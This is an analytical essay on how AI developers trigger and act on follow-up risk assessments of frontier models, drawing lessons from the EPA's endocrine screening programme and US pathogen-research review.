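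A fixed trigger suits open models particularly well. As they catch up with last year's leading models, they reach the same capability level that triggered targeted assessments of those models, so their developers have to assess them before releasing weights that nobody can withdraw. But small models keep improving too, so the number of targeted assessments will grow until the trigger no longer separates small models that need one from those that don't.

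The old tests also have to stay in use, and they become less trustworthy as their questions spread. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version may be harder, though a model that has read about old flaws has an advantage in finding them. A small developer could have to pay for a follow-up that costs more than the model did because of a false alarm from an inflated score.

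### Jumps instead of levels

A developer could follow up on frontier models that improve unusually fast. METR has already used this reasoning in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5 because the new model's estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend and OpenAI had changed nothing important in how it built or trained the model.

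Small improvements between releases can add up without triggering a follow-up. If a developer releases a model every three months and the horizon doubles every four, each model's horizon is about 1.7 times that of the model before it. A rule that requires a follow-up when the horizon doubles from one model to the next would never trigger one, although the horizon would grow eightfold in a year. The developer therefore has to compare each model with the last one that received a full follow-up. With that comparison, a fourfold threshold would trigger a follow-up at every third release, or once every nine months.

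Such a rule assumes that equal jumps in measured capability mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this doesn't hold for any current measure of AI capability, because no benchmark has a constant unit, as a temperature scale does. A small increase in score may therefore reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example by re-analysing METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

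Fithian's result is less of a problem for a frontier trigger than it seems, because difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that flat stretch, and the leading models' time horizons are now far above 30 minutes. For these models, a multiple of the time horizon may be a fair guide, at least over the range the tasks cover. Lewis's objection is harder to answer, because even a perfectly regular scale of software tasks may not match the ability to help with a weapon.

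Measuring jumps also presents two practical difficulties. The developer must test the old and new models under the same settings, or a change like the one that tripled Sol's score will look like a leap in ability. The test must also leave room for improvement, since a model that scores 97.6% can gain at most 2.4 points. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it has no perfect score to reach. But a base model hasn't had the later training that makes it a good research assistant, so its perplexity wouldn't reflect many of the gains that matter most.

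### Profiles, and tests that every model fails

Leading models that all score high on average can still have different strengths. noze notes that Astra saturated some benchmarks but, in the same tables, came fourth on a general index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A developer could ignore the average and follow up on the fields where a model stands out from its competitors.

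The differences are larger still in real research. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. These tasks are all part of the same job, and a single score would not show which of them a model can do.

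Models have the most room to improve on the newest tests of judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its capabilities index.

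If every model fails a test, or every model passes it, the results can't help choose which models to assess further. A test that every model currently fails can still give early warning, because the first model to pass would stand out. But such tests are expensive, because experts have to judge the answers.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, a saturated benchmark is weak evidence that every leading model is close to being dangerous, and sending them all to a targeted assessment may be premature. But models are also improving at real research. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, the figure will reach 90% about 15 months after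 October. A trigger based on real work would probably stay useful longer than one based on puzzles, though perhaps not by many years.

### Moving the trigger upward

A developer can also re-base the trigger by replacing the tests or raising the required score on a fixed schedule. This requires planning ahead. If a new test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2.4 before the test is ready. To stay hard for a year after that, the test needs tasks about 19 times as long as those today's models can manage. It also needs easier tasks so that current models don't all score zero.

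Recent progress makes yearly revisions look slow. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR measured progress at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier rate. At that pace, a year between revisions covers almost two years of progress at the earlier rate.

Re-basing can also move unchanged models below the trigger. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index to give more weight to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models lost tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. A regulator that used a fixed score on that index as its trigger could have exempted some of them from a follow-up required the day before. Leading models could also soon pass a trigger set near the top of the new scale. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59 on 28 October, and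 Claude Fable 5.2 soon passed it with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. If a regulator had set the trigger at 60 in late October, a model would have crossed it within about two weeks.

Whether re-basing raises the accepted risk depends on how the developer converts the old trigger. Suppose a model that scores exactly 60 on the old test scores 30 on a harder replacement. If the developer sets the new trigger at 30, it accepts the same risk as before, but every leading model still crosses the trigger. If it keeps the trigger at 60, the screen selects among the leading models again, but only because the developer now releases some models without the follow-up assessment they would once have received. The written trigger is "60 points" in both years, so a reader could easily miss the change.

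No choice of number avoids this. To justify a higher trigger, a developer needs evidence, most naturally a run of follow-ups that found nothing in models just above the old trigger. For unknown weapons, this evidence is as weak as it was for audits. If each follow-up has a 40% chance of recognising a hazardous model, as assumed for audits, ten clean results are still compatible, at the 95% level, with about 65% of models in that range being hazardous, which leaves far too much uncertainty to support a large increase.

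The accepted risk can also rise without any change to the trigger. In its deeper assessment, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is free to download. But as the available tools improve, each new model adds less, so each release in a series can look acceptable while the total danger grows. With an unknown weapon, the existing tools may be dangerous too, because nobody has checked the open models in the right field.

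A developer that raises its trigger should publish the equivalent score on the old test and the number of recent models that would have crossed the old trigger but not the new one. If that number is 20 a year and 5% of them are hazardous, the developer is releasing one hazardous model a year without a targeted assessment. It may have good reasons to accept that, but it should have to state them.

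### Testing every leading model

The last reply is to drop the trigger at the frontier and give every leading model a follow-up assessment. At the prices assumed earlier, a screen that flags every model raises the cost per model from $500,000 to $520,000 without ruling any out. The screening tests are still worth running, because their scores help reviewers choose which fields the follow-up should cover, and that matters more than the 4% a developer would save by skipping them.

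The few companies involved can probably afford the assessments, but their specialists may not have enough time to do them. Leading models now arrive faster than reviewers can finish assessing them. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026, about one every six weeks, and its own study of the company took 11 weeks. Anthropic could examine one model per generation in depth and check the others only for differences, but that would again rely on a jump rule, with the same risk of drift.

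Someone also has to decide which models count as leading. A cut-off at a fixed distance below the best public score would keep up with the frontier automatically, but it would gradually exempt increasingly capable models, just as re-basing does. It would also be measured from the wrong score if the best models aren't public. Anthropic's employees reported much larger productivity gains from an internal model than from Mythos 5, so a rule that covers only released models could leave out the most capable research assistants. Those models should get the follow-up before a company gives its staff wide access to them.

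Testing every leading model and keeping a fixed trigger for all the others seems the best combination. Most of the models examined will turn out to be harmless, but nobody has to raise the trigger to limit the workload. If there are too few specialists, the developer can review fewer fields per model and record which ones it left out. Raising the trigger would save the same time but leave no record of the unexamined fields.

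## When the follow-up changes nothing

A developer can run a follow-up assessment on every leading model and still change nothing, because the work may start too late, stop after a token effort, or end in a finding that nobody has to act on. AI developers have only a few years of experience with two-stage assessment. US agencies have run similar systems for longer, one for chemicals that disrupt hormones and one for research on dangerous pathogens, and federal auditors have examined both.

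### Fifty-two chemicals screened, none finished

In 1996 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test all pesticides for effects on human hormones. Two years later the agency created the two-tier Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program. Tier 1 is a set of 11 laboratory tests that show whether a substance can interact with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. Many substances that interact with hormones may do no damage, so Tier 2 has to establish whether a substance causes harm and at what dose.

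The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) reported in *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* that no chemical had completed the programme's second tier of testing. The programme covers about 10,000 chemicals. The EPA published a first list of 67 in 2009, which shrank to 52 as products were withdrawn, and manufacturers put those 52 through Tier 1. In 2015 the agency released the results and recommended 18 for Tier 2. By mid-2021 it had ordered human health studies for two pesticides and received no data on either. Its scientists had recommended wildlife studies for 17 of the 18, but it had ordered none.

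A second list, of 109 chemicals, came out in 2013, more than two and a half years after Congress's deadline. Congress had also told the EPA to issue 25 test orders a year from that list, enough to cover it in under five years, but by early 2021 the EPA had issued none. Over roughly the same two decades, the number of registered pesticides rose from 890 to 1,315, a net gain of about eight for every chemical the programme had screened.

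Lack of money explains only part of this. The programme received about $7.5 million in 2021 and had roughly four full-time staff, though its budget would have paid for at least seven. Staff told the inspector general that earlier managers had instructed them to act as if the programme had lost its funding.

The EPA did set its criteria for interpreting Tier 1 results in advance. It published them in 2011, after the inspector general warned that choosing them once the data arrived would look biased, and its scientists used them to pick the 18. Later managers ordered a second evaluation by a different method, which neither the public nor the agency's scientific advisers had reviewed. They applied it only to the 17 pesticides due for wildlife studies, and the draft concluded that none needed them. Because the second evaluation covered only positives, it could remove pesticides from the list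 but not add any. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it repeated its tests only on models that had met the trigger.

The EPA can also act on hormone effects through its ordinary reviews, and between 1999 and 2009 it regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides on those grounds. But those reviews didn't establish whether the 18 flagged chemicals were harmful.

The agency accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations in 2021. It promised that by September 2024 it would either order the Tier 2 tests or explain publicly why it no longer needed them. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Availability of NAMs in the EDSP* (2023), written by former EPA staff, reported limited progress on a related plan to replace the Tier 1 tests with faster, largely computer-based methods. Those methods would have flagged chemicals sooner, but chemicals that had already been flagged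 were still waiting for Tier 2 tests.

### Four pathogen projects in eight years

In 2014 the US government paused funding for research expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with a two-stage review. An agency that wanted to fund a project first decided whether researchers could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If so, it referred the project to a group of HHS specialists, who weighed the risks against the benefits and gave advice that the agency could ignore.

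By September 2022 the group had reviewed three projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. All three came from one of the 27 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By July 2025 the total had reached four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of the four projects to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the other.

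So the outcome changed for every project that reached the follow-up, but it is unclear how many should have reached it. NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year in a related category, research on listed dangerous agents and toxins. Most of them probably had nothing to do with enhancing a pathogen, so four referrals may have been the right number. Outsiders could not tell, because HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but the institute that made the referrals had written its own guidance, which told staff to err on the side of inclusion.

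HHS also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret and didn't explain how they applied their criteria. It had good reason to withhold the names, since staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in such research. But it could have described the reviewers' expertise without identifying them. Without that information, GAO could not judge whether the group had the right specialists.

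The number of referrals may also understate the system's influence. The institute's own committee let researchers choose between going to the HHS group and removing the work that would require it. Some researchers may have dropped risky experiments at that point, which would be a success for safety but would not appear in the published figures.

| Stage | Endocrine programme, to mid-2021 | Pathogen review, 2017 to July 2025 |
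|---|---|---|
| Possible candidates | About 10,000 chemicals | Not published |
| Sent to the second stage | 18 | 4 |
| Completed it | 0 | 4 |
| Outcomes changed | 0 | 4 |

The government has since replaced the pathogen system. The White House issued a combined policy on this and related research in May 2024, and an executive order a year later suspended funding for the most dangerous work until new rules were ready. Those rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), were issued in July and prohibit federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society. Projects that might fall under the prohibition go to a single independent body. Lead researchers must declare in writing whether their work qualifies, and funding agencies must send the body every declaration, positive or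 negative.

Under the new rules, experts must also expect the dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. That is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", though two experts could still disagree about whether a 5% chance qualifies. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. The American microbiologists' society says the prohibition is too broad and expects it to hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

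### Where the comparison with AI holds

Pathogen research review and AI screening are most alike in who decides whether to trigger the second stage. The agency that wanted to fund a pathogen project decided whether to refer it, and a company that wants to release a model usually runs the first screen itself. An independent second stage does little good if the interested party controls the first. The company's interest is also stronger because, unlike a funding agency, it can lose sales during a delay.

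The two American systems differ in what happens while a follow-up is unfinished. Researchers could not get money for a pathogen project until its review was over, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. Pesticides stayed on sale while Tier 2 was unfinished, so their makers lost nothing from the delay. An AI company is in the researchers' position if it withholds a model's weights until the follow-up is complete, and in the pesticide makers' position if it launches a hosted model during the review.

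Delayed follow-up does more damage with AI models than with pesticides. A pesticide's chemistry stays the same, so a Tier 2 result that arrived six years late would still have been useful, but companies replace leading AI models within months. If people use a model evenly over one year and the follow-up result arrives after six months, half of the use it could have affected is already over. If the result arrives after four weeks, that share is only about 8%.

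The comparison fails because the reviewers don't have the same knowledge. Tier 1 measures interaction with hormones, which is part of the mechanism of harm, and pathogen reviewers know which properties make a virus more dangerous. Reviewers looking for an unknown weapon have no such guide, so they are more likely to finish on time and report that they can't tell. AI companies also have far more money than a programme with four staff, and Anthropic has completed long assessments of several models for novel biological and chemical weapons. A follow-up in a large AI company therefore seems more likely to fail because reviewers can't reach a conclusion than because the company neglects the work.

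The pathogen rules don't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. They do cover plans to make such an agent in a laboratory. An interagency group will monitor AI and biology together, but a developer can't assume that the pathogen reviewers will examine its model's designs.

### High-risk as a precaution

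Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted without finishing the assessment. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of its third safety level, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would give meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

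The defence is that a test is wasted if the developer will apply the same safeguards whatever the result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model could seriously help with a known biological weapon. Its best test detects that ability 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If *p* is the initial chance and *s* the test's sensitivity, a clean result leaves a chance of

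*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

which is 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. If the safeguards are worth their cost whenever the chance exceeds 5%, the developer should apply them before the test and after it. Only a test with a sensitivity above about 88% could change its mind. The specialists would do more good by trying to break the safeguards.

This is a sound argument for a known threat, and acting on it puts protection in place sooner. Even then it has a drawback, because developers judge new models by comparison with old ones. If a later model is judged "no worse than ChatGPT agent", any uncertainty OpenAI left about ChatGPT agent applies to the later model too. The developer still has to check whether the model needs the next level of safeguards. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the model didn't need its fourth level.

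For an unknown weapon the argument fails, because it assumes that suitable safeguards exist. Let *H* be the expected harm from a hazardous model, *c* the cost of the safeguards, and *e* the share of the harm they would prevent. Applying them is worthwhile if

*p* · *e* · *H* > *c*

A filter for biological weapons can have a high *e* against a biological threat, because its designers know which requests to block, but its *e* is close to zero against a weapon from a field that nobody has reviewed. The condition then fails even if the developer is certain that the model is hazardous. The developer uses the follow-up to find out which field to protect, so skipping it leaves *e* close to zero.

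Suppose Heron's developer declares the model high-risk in research "as a precaution" when it scores 67. The developer could block all requests in the two physical sciences where Heron is strongest, but that would do nothing about a hazard in a third field. Some precautions help even when no specific threat has been identified. Strong security makes the weights harder to steal, whatever the thief wants them for, and limiting access to known users makes misuse easier to trace. A developer can apply these measures immediately to make conditions safer during the follow-up, but they don't justify cancelling it.

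### What companies have promised to do with results

A precautionary label commits a company to its safeguards, but a completed follow-up may require very little of it, depending on how the company worded its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

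For each area, the table compares the median score with the score an imaginary company would get if it matched, on each criterion, the best commitment any of the twelve had made.

| Area | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Several of the weakest points affect whether a follow-up can change anything. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so a reviewer who found a danger would have no agreed level to compare it with. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and many leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards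 without specifying them in advance. Under such a policy, a company could consider a pause after an alarming result and decide against it without breaking any commitment.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct. A company can act more cautiously than its policy requires, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice and that scoring them involves judgement. They work, or have worked, at SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and they took their ideal policy from earlier work that informed those ratings. A company could reasonably dispute some of the criteria. Anthropic and Microsoft have since revised their policies.

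Vague wording matters more as laws begin to rely on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a violation is hard to prove when the framework says only that the developer "may consider" an action. Firmer commitments expose a company to more fines, which gives it a reason to stay vague.

The governance row is encouraging because moving from 20% to 75% doesn't require a research breakthrough. Companies can decide who has a veto, when a review is due and what to publish even if they don't know how to measure an unknown weapon.

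### Deciding beforehand what a result would change

Before a follow-up begins, the developer can write down which results would lead to which decisions. If it can't think of a result that would change anything, it should cancel the test and use the specialists elsewhere. In a search for unknown weapons, the questions can't mention a particular weapon, but they can be about help with research. For example, Heron's developer might commit to limiting access in a field and commissioning a closer study of possible harms if reviewers find that Heron saves an expert team at least a month on two of three hard problems in that field. If Heron saves less than a week on all three, the developer would release the model there with ordinary monitoring. For results in between, a named person would decide and would have to give reasons.

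In the endocrine programme, criteria written in advance gave a definite answer in 2015, when the EPA's scientists recommended 23 studies of 18 pesticides. But the criteria didn't bind later managers. A developer should be able to correct a bad criterion, provided it publishes the change with its reasons and applies the new criterion to every earlier result, including those of models that passed.

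### Deadlines that cost something to miss

Congress gave the EPA a deadline for its second list and an annual quota of test orders. The agency missed the deadline by years and never issued an order, and the inspector general describes no penalty for either failure. The EPA also agreed in 2011 to review the programme every year, but ten years later nobody could produce a record of a review.

The inspector general's more promising idea was to consider requiring Tier 1 data for pesticide registration. Manufacturers would then have to supply the data before selling a new product, just as researchers had to pass review before receiving money. The equivalent for AI is to bar the developer from publishing the weights, raising usage limits, connecting the model to new tools or releasing its successor until the follow-up report is complete.

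A deadline can also produce rushed work, as Anthropic found with its three-month limit. The new pathogen rules give the independent body a target of 90 days "to the extent practicable", and 30 days for urgent cases. This flexibility seems sensible because reviews vary in difficulty. The developer could set a similar target for the whole follow-up and a firm date for a first report listing the fields examined, the tests still running and any reason for concern.

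If a temporary limit has an end date, a developer can do nothing and wait for the limit to lapse. The countdown should therefore start when reviewers begin work and pause if the developer withholds access or staff.

### Reviewers with access and authority

Independent auditors found the failures in both American systems, which is good evidence that outsiders can detect a follow-up that changes nothing. Auditors can't force an agency to act, however, and the evidence that their findings lead to repairs is mixed. The EPA's inspector general reported in 2011 that the programme lacked a plan, outcome measures and annual reviews, and found the same gaps in 2021. HHS had not carried out GAO's main recommendations on pathogen review nearly three years after receiving them. But by December 2025 agencies had implemented all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made over a decade on the safety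 and security of pathogen research.

AI companies have begun to show outside reviewers confidential material. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and calls its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic also relied on non-public evidence. Reviewers need such access to assess unknown weapons, because the most informative results may be too dangerous to publish. But these reviewers only advise the company, which makes the final decision. Few companies have strong internal checks either. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve policies scored zero for involving internal audit, and that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

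The new pathogen rules improve on the old ones by giving the independent body the negative declarations as well as the positive ones. Each year, the body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative declarations. Researchers who deliberately make a false declaration can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. However, the rules set no minimum for audits, so the body could audit none and still comply. An AI developer that copied the idea should set a minimum.

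Outside reviewers can affect a decision without having a veto. A company could let them start a follow-up when they disagree with a low screening score, and require a senior executive to answer their findings in writing before release. The executive could still overrule them, but would have to sign a statement of the reasons.

### Publishing how often a decision changed

A developer could publish four numbers each year: how many models crossed the trigger, how many follow-ups began, how many finished, and how many changed a decision. The endocrine programme's 18 recommended chemicals and zero completed second-tier studies would have stood out in such a table within a year or two. Publication is feasible even for sensitive work, since HHS posted the outcomes of its four pathogen reviews. GAO has asked the department to publish more, including the total number of higher-risk projects its agencies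 support, and officials at two of the agencies favoured releasing such general information. The new independent body must report its recommendations publicly every year, but the rules don't require funding agencies to publish their resulting decisions, which would show whether the reviews changed anything.

A developer needs a benchmark to interpret the rate. In the earlier example with 40 models, the follow-up confirmed 23% of the flagged models as hazardous. Under those assumptions, the chance that 12 follow-ups in a row would find nothing is only about 4% (0.77¹²), so a developer with that record should suspect either its assumptions or its follow-up. But if reviewers picked the right field only half the time, the chance would rise to about 23%, and the same record would be much weaker evidence of a fault. Very high rates are also ambiguous. Four changed outcomes out of four are compatible,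 at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 47%, and they may mean only that the funding agency referred the obvious cases.

Neither system shows that publishing the rate makes reviewers more effective. A developer could also raise its own rate with trivial changes, because adding a sentence to a usage policy would count the same as withholding a model's weights. The developer should therefore list each change with the finding that prompted it, and include any model it altered or withdrew to avoid a follow-up.
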